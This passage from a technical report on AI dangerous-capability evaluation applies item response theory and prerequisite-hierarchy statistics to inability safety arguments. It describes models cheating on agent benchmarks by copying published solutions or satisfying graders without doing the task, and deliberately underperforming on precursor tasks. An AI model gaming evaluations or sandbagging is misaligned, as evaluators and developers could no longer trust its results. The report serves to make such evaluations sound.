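
To address this, they capped the estimated rates. With a cap of 10%, the true structure won every time as long as the true rates were no higher than 50%, even though many of them exceeded the cap. In the wrong structures, many estimates were exactly at the cap, which is a useful warning sign.

Evaluators of AI models can check the fitted slip rate against the rate they measured through repeated attempts. If the measured rate is 2% and the fitted rate is 10%, the restricted version is probably treating real violations as slips. Without repeated attempts, evaluators should cap the slip rate before seeing the results, since a cap chosen afterwards could be adjusted until the hierarchy fits. If the cap is too low, however, ordinary slips will count as violations.

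The basic local independence model assumes that a task's error rates are the same in every knowledge state, but *Naïve Tests of Basic Local Independence Model's Invariance* (2015) warns that the model can fit well even when this is false. Suppose models that can do the precursor but not the threat task still fail the precursor 2% of the time, while models that can do the threat task fail the precursor 15% of the time. A single average rate would hide this difference, which might be the first sign that some models do the threat task in a way that doesn't require the precursor. Evaluators should therefore measure the slip rate separately for models that can do the threat task.

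### Fitting with few models

These methods come from educational testing, where data are plentiful. Ma and Xu simulated between 200 and 1,000 respondents. Braaten notes that earlier studies usually got reasonable estimates with an average of 60 respondents for each possible response pattern. At that rate, four tasks would require 960 AI models and six would require 3,840, far more than any realistic panel would include.

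Small panels also can't support many parameters. With a single attempt at each task, the eight-state hypothesis about the break-in has 15 unknowns: seven free state probabilities and eight error rates. Four tasks provide only 15 independent numbers, so none would be left to test the hypothesis. Sharing error rates across tasks, as Dayton and Macready did, reduces the unknowns to nine. Software for probabilistic Guttman scales offers the same option, according to RDocumentation. But shared rates are hard to justify when one task is a multiple-choice question and another is a long attack.

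With a small panel of models, it is usually better to work in stages than to estimate everything at once. Evaluators can first measure each model's success rates through repeated and varied attempts, then decide which models have mastered each task, and use the statistical model only for the doubtful cases. For those cases, they can report how the violation count changes across the plausible range of error rates. More attempts make each model's results more certain, but they can't lower the upper bound on the violation rate because they don't add informative models.

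## Item response models: what a difficulty scale can and cannot show

An *item response model* gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and calculates the probability of success from the two. Researchers now use item response models widely on AI benchmarks, partly because a common scale lets them compare AI models that took different tests. The scale also orders the tasks by difficulty, but this order does not by itself establish a prerequisite hierarchy, because a task can be easier than another for every AI model without being a prerequisite for it.

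### The Rasch model

The simplest version is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of passing a task as

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so software estimates them together from the response matrix by searching for the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. An AI model gets a high ability estimate if it passes difficult tasks, and a task gets a high difficulty estimate if able models fail it. Ability and difficulty affect the probability of a pass only through their difference, so adding 5 to every value would leave the probabilities unchanged, and the analyst has to choose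 the zero point.

The Rasch model gives a simple way to estimate the difficulty gap between two tasks. It implies that AI models that pass exactly one of the tasks will pass the easier one e^gap times as often as the harder one, whatever their abilities. In the earlier panel of 20, nine models passed only the precursor and one passed only the hard task, so the estimated gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. The model that passed only the hard task violates the hierarchy, but the Rasch model allows for such violations, and the gap is estimated from how often they occur. With no violations, the estimated gap would be infinite.

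### Why a correct order still allows violations

Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1, the supposed precursor has a difficulty of 0 and the hard task has a difficulty of 2. Under the Rasch model, the AI model passes the precursor 73% of the time and the hard task 27% of the time. The two results are independent once we know the ability, so the chance of a violation, where the AI model passes the hard task but fails the precursor, is 0.27 × 0.27, or 7%. Even when the AI model passes the hard task, its chance of failing the precursor is still 27%. For a real precursor, that chance would be zero apart from slips.

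In a panel of mixed ability, the tasks will look related, as they did in Linacre's simulated data. Suppose half the AI models have an ability of −1 and the other half have an ability of 3. Then 39% of all the models fail the precursor, but only 9% of the models that pass the hard task fail it. The scalability coefficient H would be 0.77, which counts as strong, although neither task depends on the other.

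If a single ability explains success on both tasks, a wide gap in difficulty makes it rare for an AI model that can pass the hard task to fail the precursor. A model that passes the hard task half the time fails the precursor 12% of the time if the gap is 2, but only 1% of the time if the gap is 4.6. A safety argument could tolerate exceptions that rare. But the single-ability assumption is most likely to be wrong for a model with an unusual mix of skills, which is the kind of model a developer should worry about.

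If 27% is how often one AI model fails the precursor over repeated runs, the violations will disappear once evaluators run each task enough times and apply the same mastery rule to both. Under a 50% rule, each AI model masters every task whose difficulty is below its ability, so the tasks form a perfect chain. This chain follows from assuming a single ability, so it isn't a finding about the tasks.

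Most benchmark data contain only one answer per model and question. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected one response to each question from up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's answers. In data like these, a 27% failure rate at a given ability means that 27% of the models with that ability fail. Some of those models may fail every time, and evaluators need repeated attempts to find out which.

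### When the order changes with ability

The *two-parameter model* adds a *discrimination* a for each task, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The Rasch model assumes that all tasks have the same discrimination. If they don't, the order of difficulty can reverse at some ability levels. Suppose the precursor has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, while the hard task has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. Under a two-parameter logistic model, an AI model with ability above about 1.33 is then more likely to pass the hard task than the precursor.

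| Ability | Passes the precursor | Passes the hard task | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 19% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% | 22% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 24% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% | 18% |

Above an ability of 1.33, models are more likely to pass the "harder" task than its precursor. At an ability of 2, violations are more common than the expected pattern of passing only the precursor, which occurs 9% of the time. Ambiguous instructions in the precursor could cause this reversal by making even strong models fail it occasionally. Informative models tend to have high ability, so an order estimated mainly from weak models may be wrong for them.

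Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold among the questions within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But estimates for particular questions were unreliable. When the researchers randomly split the AI models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating questions in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Evaluators can therefore expect the difficulty order of some questions to reverse, but they will often be unsure which ones, or at what ability.

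*Invariant item ordering* means that tasks keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability. The Rasch model guarantees it, while the two-parameter model does so only for tasks with equal discrimination. It can also fail in models that sort test-takers into two groups. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) gives an example in which one question is harder than another for people who lack a skill but easier for people who have it.

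Evaluators can test this property without assuming any particular curve. They group AI models by their scores on other tasks, then compare the pass rates of the two tasks within each group. If the easier task is a precursor, its pass rate must be at least as high as the harder task's in every group. A clear reversal among strong models therefore counts against the precursor claim, even if different models attempted the two tasks. Finding no reversal doesn't establish the claim, because the Rasch model also produces none.

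Myszkowski (2020), in *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, tested the order of 12 visual puzzles using the results of 499 students. One of his questions was whether a test could stop once someone had failed a puzzle or two, since they would probably fail the harder ones too. Inability arguments rely on the same inference. He measured the invariance of the order with the coefficient H^T, which is H with the roles of test-takers and tasks swapped. It was 0.475, which is "medium" by the usual rules of thumb. Yet the original data contained 2,021 cases of a student passing a harder puzzle and failing an easier one, about four per student. An order can therefore be fairly consistent for a group even when individual members often violate it.

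### Skills that compensate for each other and skills that are all required

A single scale can't represent an AI model that is strong in one skill and weak in another. *Multidimensional* item response models give each AI model several abilities. In a *compensatory* version, the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d).

In a *conjunctive*, or non-compensatory, version, the task has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the probabilities multiply:

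P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a break-in needs skill at scanning networks and skill at exploiting software flaws, and all the difficulties are zero.

| Abilities | Compensatory version | Conjunctive version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in both | 88% | 53% |
| 4 in exploiting flaws, −2 in scanning | 88% | 12% |

A precursor claim needs the conjunctive version, in which the chance of completing the attack can't exceed the chance of completing its scanning part, however good the AI model is at the rest. The compensatory version has no such limit, because a large enough strength in one skill can offset any weakness in the other.

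This limit applies to a proxy task only if the proxy requires just the skill in question, and no more of it than the threat task does. An AI model's success rate on the threat task then can't exceed its success rate on the proxy. This no longer holds if the proxy also requires something the threat task doesn't, such as a strict answer format.

Jo and Wilson (2026) describe similar models for skills that a test-taker either has or lacks in *Position*, a paper on what benchmark scores measure. One version requires every listed skill, while another requires any one of them. These match the break-in hypotheses "d needs both b and c" and "d needs either b or c", with slip and guess rates added. But Jo and Wilson warn that all such models treat errors as random, whereas AI systems' performance shifts systematically with wording, settings and context.

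Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on real data in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They used 1,040 questions from eight kinds of planning task, such as deciding whether an action is possible or whether a goal is reachable. They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families in three ways: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and keeping notes in files. Each combination of model and method counted as a separate test-taker.

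| Version | AIC (lower is better) | Accuracy on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,245 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 23,033 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, conjunctive | 20,978 | 86.1% |

AIC measures fit and penalises extra parameters. BIC, which penalises them differently, also favoured the conjunctive version with two abilities. Versions with three or four conjunctive abilities predicted slightly better, but not by enough to justify the added complexity.

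Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as working out which actions are possible and what they change, and the second as working out which goals are reachable and which steps every plan must include. The first improved with larger models and step-by-step reasoning, but the second barely changed. If a threat task needs both abilities, a proxy for the second would stay useful for longer, because models would keep failing it.

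The evidence for this structure is modest because accuracy rises by only 1.4 percentage points, the AI models are small, and results from one model under three methods are not independent. The two abilities are also statistical constructs. A good fit to the conjunctive version suggests that planning questions draw on both, but it doesn't show that any of the eight tasks is a precursor of another.

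A single ability is not enough to explain AI models' scores on safety benchmarks either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in scores, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. Refusals can therefore produce false violations of a prerequisite hierarchy on safety benchmarks too.

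The researchers also used the fitted scale to look for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. To test this check, they instructed AI models to be extremely cautious on selected questions, so that the models would seem safer than they were. The check detected at least 80% of these cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Evaluators can use it to find results worth investigating, but a genuine violation of a hierarchy could produce the same pattern.

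### Tasks that are harder for one group of models

A task shows *differential item functioning* if two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing it. For AI models, the groups might be families from different companies. This matters if most of the informative models come from one family, because a task order estimated from other families may not apply to that family.

Comparing pass rates isn't enough to detect the problem, because one family may be more capable overall. Evaluators need *anchor items*, which are tasks they believe to be equally difficult for both families. They estimate difficulties separately in each family, line up the two scales so that the anchors match, and check whether any other task still differs in difficulty. For example, a precursor might have a difficulty of 0 in one family and 1.5 in the other, while the hard task has a difficulty of 1 in both,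 so the supposed precursor would be the harder task in the second family.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this method to compare languages. They gave about 100 AI models translated versions of two benchmarks, including 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages. As anchors, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They concluded that the differences between languages came from particular questions rather than from any language as a whole.

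Under the Rasch model, the standard deviation of a mathematics question's difficulty rank across languages averaged 48 places out of 250, and was 92 for the least stable question. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages was 0.54 for the order of difficulty and 0.19 for the order of discrimination, which was estimated with the two-parameter model. Estimation error probably explains part of this variation, but the mathematics is the same in every language, so the difficulties must also reflect wording and how well the models read each language. A proxy task's difficulty could likewise depend on how the task is presented.

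The comparison is harder between model families. Dhar and colleagues could give every translation to the same AI models, but two families share no members, and each may include only a few models that pass the hard task. Choosing anchor questions is also risky, because some may look stable in one sample partly by luck. Evaluators should choose the anchors before seeing the results, or check them on other models.

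### The Epoch index and its four-axis extension

The best-known difficulty scale for AI comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They predict an AI model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. They used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and fixed the scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units and continually updated data.

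The scale works well for tracking overall progress. Capability on it closely follows METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate (R² = 0.85). But Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture everything an AI model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. They also think the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models have done well on them yet. For the same reason, a rarely completed threat task could look further out of reach than it is.

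Ho and colleagues' prediction errors show signs of differences between model families. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. It is also only weak evidence of differential item functioning, because each benchmark contains many kinds of question and the analysis didn't use anchors.

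The problem is more obvious when the test-takers include people. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many AI models do the opposite. A scale that gives each benchmark a single difficulty can't put these two in the right order for both groups.

A 2026 extension of the index therefore rates each test-taker on four ability axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the software found different axes. The analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that newer AI models in a family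 tend to be better than older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently.

The extension is compensatory, meaning that strength in one skill can offset weakness in another. That isn't strong evidence against conjunctive requirements, where a task needs every skill, because the analysts also tried a conjunctive version and the fit did not converge. Benchmark averages can also hide such requirements. If half the questions in a benchmark need only skill A and the other half need only skill B, an AI model with A alone will score about 50%. The skills seem to compensate for each other in the average, even though neither helps with a question that needs the other. Evaluators testing a precursor claim therefore need results for individual tasks.

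### Difficulty ratings that don't depend on a panel of AI models

In all the methods above, a task's estimated difficulty depends on which AI models attempted it. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") instead bases difficulty on the task itself. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a task demands, for example in logical reasoning or scientific knowledge, from 0 to "5 or above". A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers then tested 15 AI models on those questions. An AI model's ability on each scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

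Zhou and colleagues give the example of an AI model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low, although the third is much higher than necessary. This reading is conjunctive, but the study's main predictions come from a separate program trained on the demand levels. The ADeLe Team reports that, on unfamiliar tasks, when this program compares a question an AI model gets right with one the model gets wrong, it gives the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The program is useful for predicting performance, but far from reliable enough to rule out success on a dangerous task.

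One of ADeLe's rubrics measures volume, the amount of work a task involves. If a question consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right, someone who gets each one right 90% of the time will pass about 35% of the time. A scale based on pass rates would place this question next to a single, much harder sum with the same pass rate. ADeLe gives the two different profiles, which helps evaluators spot a proxy task that is hard only because it is long.

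ADeLe still depends on a population of people. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues bases the levels on how large a group of people would have to be to include someone who succeeds. At level 3, a group of 1,000 would have more than a 95% chance of including at least one such person. The same tasks may be hard for an AI model for other reasons, or not hard at all.

The ADeLe Team prefers rubrics to factor analysis because the structure of human abilities changes little over time, while new AI models keep replacing old ones. Studies have also disagreed about how many abilities language models have. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, Ilic found only one that year, and Burnham at Epoch found two in 2025. The team attributes the disagreement mainly to changing panels of AI models and to sets of benchmarks that were too narrow. It makes a similar criticism of the Epoch index, whose scale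 can shift as models and benchmarks are added or removed.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) offers a different diagnosis from the ADeLe Team's, though he doesn't respond to them directly. He argues that factor analysis of AI benchmarks mostly picks up model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. He therefore treats size as a known influence on the abilities. This fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws. It removes one source of misleading factors, but the results still depend on the panel.

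That dependence is a particular problem for prerequisite claims. Factor analysis can't detect a skill that every model in the panel has, so it can't find a true precursor using informative models alone. Adding weaker models that lack the precursor makes it detectable, but these models usually lack many other skills too, so the precursor may be impossible to separate from general ability.

ADeLe's ratings avoid this problem, but each rating is a claim about what a task requires, much like an expert's judgement. Evaluators can use the ratings to write down an order, then look for AI models that reliably pass tasks whose demands are well above their measured abilities. Such a model may be doing those tasks without the skill that the rubric lists as required.

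## Finding out why a model passed the hard task and failed the easy one

If a model keeps passing the hard task and failing the precursor when both are repeated, chance errors can't explain the violation. Evaluators then have to find the cause, because some causes refute the prerequisite claim and others are unrelated to it. The table lists six possible causes in the order evaluators should check them. The first checks take the least effort, and the later ones make sense only if both tasks work properly.

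| Cause | Observation that identifies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key or grader | The result changes once evaluators repair the task or its grading | The hierarchy stands |
| Hard task passed from memory or by cheating | The model fails a fresh variant of the hard task | The hierarchy stands, and the model is no longer informative |
| Refusal, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance on the precursor | The model passes the same precursor with better elicitation | The hierarchy stands |
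| Difficulty that only the precursor has | The model passes a rewritten precursor without the extra demand | The evaluators need a new proxy |
| A different route to the hard task | The transcript shows another method, and blocking it makes the model fail | The claim is false as written, but can be restated with the extra route |
| A true gap in the supposed prerequisite | The model does the hard task in the expected way without the skill, and so do unrelated models | The claim is false |

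The safety argument may fail even if the hierarchy holds. If a grading error or weak elicitation made one model fail the precursor, the same fault may explain why the developer's own model failed it. Evaluators who repair a proxy task should therefore run it again on the developer's model.

The following invented violation illustrates all six checks. Every hypothesis about the simulated break-in implied that a model must be able to scan a network (a) to complete the full attack (d). Suppose a model counts as having mastered a task if it succeeds in at least 5 of 20 attempts. One model completes the attack in 12 of 20 attempts but fails all 20 scans.

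### The answer key and the grader

Faulty tasks are common enough that evaluators should suspect the task first. Truong and colleagues analysed 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer key. They found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%.

Audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 found higher rates of broken tasks. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in which a model must change a real code repository so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken, after an automated pipeline marked 27% and human engineers marked 34%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the same tasks, or 66%. About half of those changes concerned the grading setup or the software environment. Excluding these and a few miscellaneous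 edits leaves 212 repaired or removed tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults in at least 59% of 138 tasks from an older benchmark. But OpenAI had chosen these tasks from those its o3 model often failed. If the benchmark's other 362 tasks were all sound, the fault rate across all 500 would be 16%.

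Faults in the precursor matter most when they cause correct answers to be rejected. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a program had to report an application's name when it couldn't read the application's records. Models followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instructions mentioned dropping ".app", all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done. They examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and all earlier configurations had failed the same 18. Evaluators therefore can't assume that models lack a skill just because they all fail a task.

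Faults in the hard task can let a wrong solution pass. The tests for one task checked only how a data cache handled errors, so code that stored and retrieved nothing passed them.

Evaluators can start by regrading the stored answers by hand. They can then ask a specialist who hasn't seen the reference solution to do the task from the instructions alone, as Dan and colleagues did before accepting a repaired instruction. Statistical screening can help them choose which questions to examine, but Hardy and colleagues don't try to diagnose why a question looks bad.

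In the invented case, the grader rejected two correct scans because they gave service names instead of port numbers. Regrading raises the model's score to 2 out of 20, still below the pass mark. A security engineer completes the scan easily from the instructions, so the other 18 failures need another explanation.

### Memory and cheating on the hard task

A model that remembers the solution to the hard task may pass it without being able to do the easy one. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a snippet of a task description from SWE-bench Verified, the model reproduced the exact code change that had fixed the original bug. The same model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, partly because their tests required details missing from the instructions.

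Models can also cheat during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two ways they do this, by finding the solution somewhere it should not have been available or by satisfying the grading program without doing the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Hamin and Edelman work, searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations. Cheating produced a success in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where models must exploit known software flaws. Pass rates on threat tasks are also low, so a few cheated passes could make up much of the informative group.

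Copying doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, where the solutions were available, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. A fresh variant of the hard task gives better evidence than the transcript alone, because it also guards against memorized solutions. In a simulated break-in, evaluators can change the addresses, the passwords and the location of the flaw, and limit internet access. They should also give both versions to other models, in case the new one is harder.

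It can be hard to tell cheating from a legitimate alternative. CAISI describes a CVE-Bench task in which GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang, but instead flooded the server with random data. CAISI now counts this as a failure, which is reasonable for a test of whether a model can exploit that flaw. But flooding may also work on real servers, which matters if the safety argument is about attackers taking servers offline. CAISI also warns in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that overly strict rules can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting. Evaluators should check whether the method would work outside the test and, if so, treat it as a different route.

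In the invented case, the evaluators had mistakenly left the solution in a setup file on the network, and 3 of the 12 successful attacks relied on it. On a fresh network without the file, the model completed 9 of 20 attacks, which was still enough to pass the hard task.

### Refusals and weak elicitation

In the next check, evaluators keep the precursor the same and change how they run the model. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. Evaluators can often tell what to change by reading the transcripts, for example if the model refuses, misuses a tool or runs out of time.

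Testing one alternative setup may not be enough. Dan and colleagues ran three models on 642 coding tasks with three *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. GLM-5.3's success rate varied by less than one percentage point, but Inkling's ranged from 84% to 92%. Evaluators who had tested only GLM-5.3 would have concluded that the scaffold hardly mattered.

Fine-tuning is a stronger form of elicitation, but it can teach the skill instead of revealing it. If evaluators fine-tune the model before it attempts the precursor, they should also give the fine-tuned version the hard task and compare the two results. A model may also fail on purpose, so evaluators should count the skill as present if any form of elicitation brings it out.

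In the invented case, the model refused four of the scans. The evaluators switch to a version without refusal training, give it a second scanning tool and extend the time limit, but the score rises only to 3 out of 20.

### Demands that only the precursor makes

A precursor can contain an obstacle that the hard task lacks, even if its steps are a proper subset of the hard task's steps. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built pairs of questions this way and examined mathematics problems where GPT-4 did better on the harder version. In one case, the easier question included unnecessary information. GPT-4 reached the right answer, then used the extra information in another step and got the question wrong. In other cases, it misread what the question was asking for or started counting from the wrong day.

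These questions had correct answers, so repairing the grader would not have helped. Evaluators can remove one demand at a time from the precursor task and see whether the model starts to pass. If it does, the original task was measuring more than the skill the hard task needs. The rewritten task becomes the new proxy, and evaluators have to run every informative model on it, as well as the developer's own. The new task may also be easier, so the developer's model may now pass it.

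The scan task in the invented case asks for a complete list of 40 machines, while the attack requires finding only one or two. The evaluators write a shorter version that asks for any two machines and the services on them. The model still succeeds only 3 times out of 20, so the length of the list was not the problem.

### Another way to do the hard task

Evaluators now need to know how the model completes the attack. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system CAISI built to search large numbers of transcripts. Language models read each transcript, score it for known kinds of cheating, and can flag an "unintended solution". CAISI found these reviewers much more reliable when they also had the intended solution. Evaluators testing a prerequisite claim can use the same flag to find successes that bypass the precursor.

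A transcript shows which steps the model took, but it may not show whether the model needed them. Evaluators can test this by blocking the suspected route and rerunning the hard task. In the invented case, the model doesn't scan the network in any of its nine successful attacks. Instead, it reads the other machines' addresses from a configuration file on the first machine it reaches. When the evaluators remove the addresses from the file, the model fails all 20 attacks.

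The attack therefore needs either scanning or the ability to find addresses in files, not scanning in particular. Unless real networks lack such files, the developer can conclude that its model can't carry out the attack only if the model fails a proxy for each skill.

### A skill the hard task doesn't need

If the model had kept succeeding after the evaluators changed the file, they would have looked for a third route. Sometimes there is no other route, and the experts were wrong about what the usual one requires. For example, they might claim that a model must be able to explain a software flaw in words before it can exploit it. A model that writes exploits in the usual way but can't explain the flaws under any form of elicitation would refute that claim. Evaluators should then remove the prerequisite, because adding another route wouldn't explain the result.

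Finding the same pattern in unrelated model families makes this explanation more convincing, because the result is less likely to come from one model's peculiarities. Yang and colleagues found that different models were inconsistent on entirely different questions. Agreement between families is useful only after the earlier checks, however, because shared grading faults can also make unrelated models fail together, and CAISI found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI exploited loopholes in the same CVE-Bench tasks. A genuine violation still counts even if no other model repeats it.

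In the invented case, three other models, all from different companies, complete the attack. Two pass the scan. The third fails it and uses the configuration file, as the first model did. So two of the four informative models violate the original claim, and the evaluators have found no violation of the weaker claim.

### Checking the results that fit

Each of these checks gives evaluators a reason to remove a violation from the count. If they apply the checks only to violations, the hierarchy will look better supported even when it is false.

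Suppose 20 models pass the hard task and four of them fail the precursor, a violation rate of 20%. The evaluators investigate those four. Two had copied the solution to the hard task, so the evaluators exclude them, and a third had failed the precursor only because of a grading error. That leaves one violation among 18 models, or 6%. The evaluators then investigate the 16 models that were recorded as passing both tasks. Four of these had also copied the solution and are excluded. Of the other 12, two had passed the precursor only because the grader accepted a wrong answer. That makes three violations among 14 models, or 21%.

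Errors in real data can be just as balanced. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) audited a set of programming tasks and regraded 1,890 stored answers. The audit changed 83 passes to fails and 87 fails to passes, so the overall success rate barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%. Correcting only the wrongly failed answers would have raised it to 95.6%. The full set of corrections doubled the gap between the best and worst models, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, so a stable average can hide large changes for individual models.

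Evaluators should therefore decide which checks to run, and what evidence will count as an explanation, before they see the results. They should then apply the checks to every informative model. If checking them all is impractical, they can check a random sample of the models that fit and use it to estimate how many violations they have missed. The rules also need to be able to turn passes into fails, as well as fails into passes. Dan and colleagues gave unsuccessful runs a second attempt if they had crashed or reached the time limit. They applied this rule to every combination of model and scaffold, but it could only turn fails into passes.

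The people doing the checks should not know which results are violations. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which AI reviewers never saw a task's difficulty or how often models passed it. The auditors could condemn a task only after running code that demonstrated the fault, for example a correct solution that the tests rejected. A prerequisite test needs a similar standard, because plausible suspicions are often wrong. The engineers working with Dan and colleagues rejected the reported faults in 45 of the 200 tasks that their audits had flagged.

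Evaluators should keep unexplained violations in the count. They should also publish the number of violations before and after the checks, with the reason for each change, so that readers can judge whether the results support the hierarchy or the evaluators explained away the violations.

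## What tests on language models have found so far

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models solve a harder problem but fail an easier one that it seems to depend on. They have compared models' answers to easy and hard versions of the same question, and examined the order in which models learn skills during training and their results on a school curriculum. None of this work was designed to test an inability argument. Most of it compares many questions within one model, whereas a safety argument requires comparing many models on one pair of tasks. The results still give some idea of how well failure on an easier question predicts failure on a harder one.

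### Easy and hard versions of the same question

In 2024, Yang and colleagues published ConsisEval, a set of questions in pairs, one easy and one harder. They took 732 easy questions from public tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following, had GPT-4 draft harder versions with extra steps or requirements, and had people select and correct the drafts. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

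Their *consistency score* is the chance that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the harder one. They estimate the model's success rate on each question by sampling repeatedly, then calculate

consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard),

where the sums run over all the pairs. If a model solves an easy question 80% of the time and its harder version 50% of the time, multiplying gives a 40% chance that it solves both. This is valid because the two answers come from separate runs, so success in one can't affect the other.

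Under this formula, the score is the average success rate on the easy questions, with more weight on pairs whose harder version the model usually solves. It exceeds the plain average only if the model tends to do well on both versions of the same question. Shared steps would have this effect. A familiar topic would too, because the harder question reuses much of the easier one's text, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

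GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models, at 92.2%. This score should be compared with its accuracy on all the easy questions. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often a model solves the harder question after failing the easier one. Concluding that a model can't solve the harder question because it failed the easier one assumes that this rate is close to zero.

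| | Solves the easy question | Solves it, given success on the harder one | Solves the harder question | Solves it, given failure on the easy one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, code | 85.5% | 88.1% | 80.8% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 84.2% | 91.8% | 74.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 96.2% | 96.8% | 92.8% | 78% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat, code | 34.5% | 74.7% | 20.7% | 8% |

On code, GPT-4 Turbo's chance of solving the harder question fell only from 81% to 66% when it failed the easy one. For the much weaker Llama2-70B-Chat, the chance fell from 21% to 8%. A second measure that Yang and colleagues propose gives the same ranking. It places each model's consistency score on a scale from the model's accuracy on easy questions (0%) to an estimated maximum for a model of that ability (100%). On code, GPT-4 Turbo scored 35% and Llama2-70B-Chat scored 82%.

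One possible reason is that most of the strong model's remaining failures were slips, which have little to do with whether it can solve the harder question. The consistency score doesn't distinguish slips from missing skills. Suppose a model always solves the harder question in 100 pairs and has a consistency score of 88%. It might solve every easy question 88% of the time, or it might always solve 88 of them and never solve the other 12. If mastery means solving a question in at least half of the attempts, the first case has no violations and the second has 12. Yang and colleagues found pairs in which GPT-4 was more likely to solve the harder question, but they don't report what share of all pairs these were.

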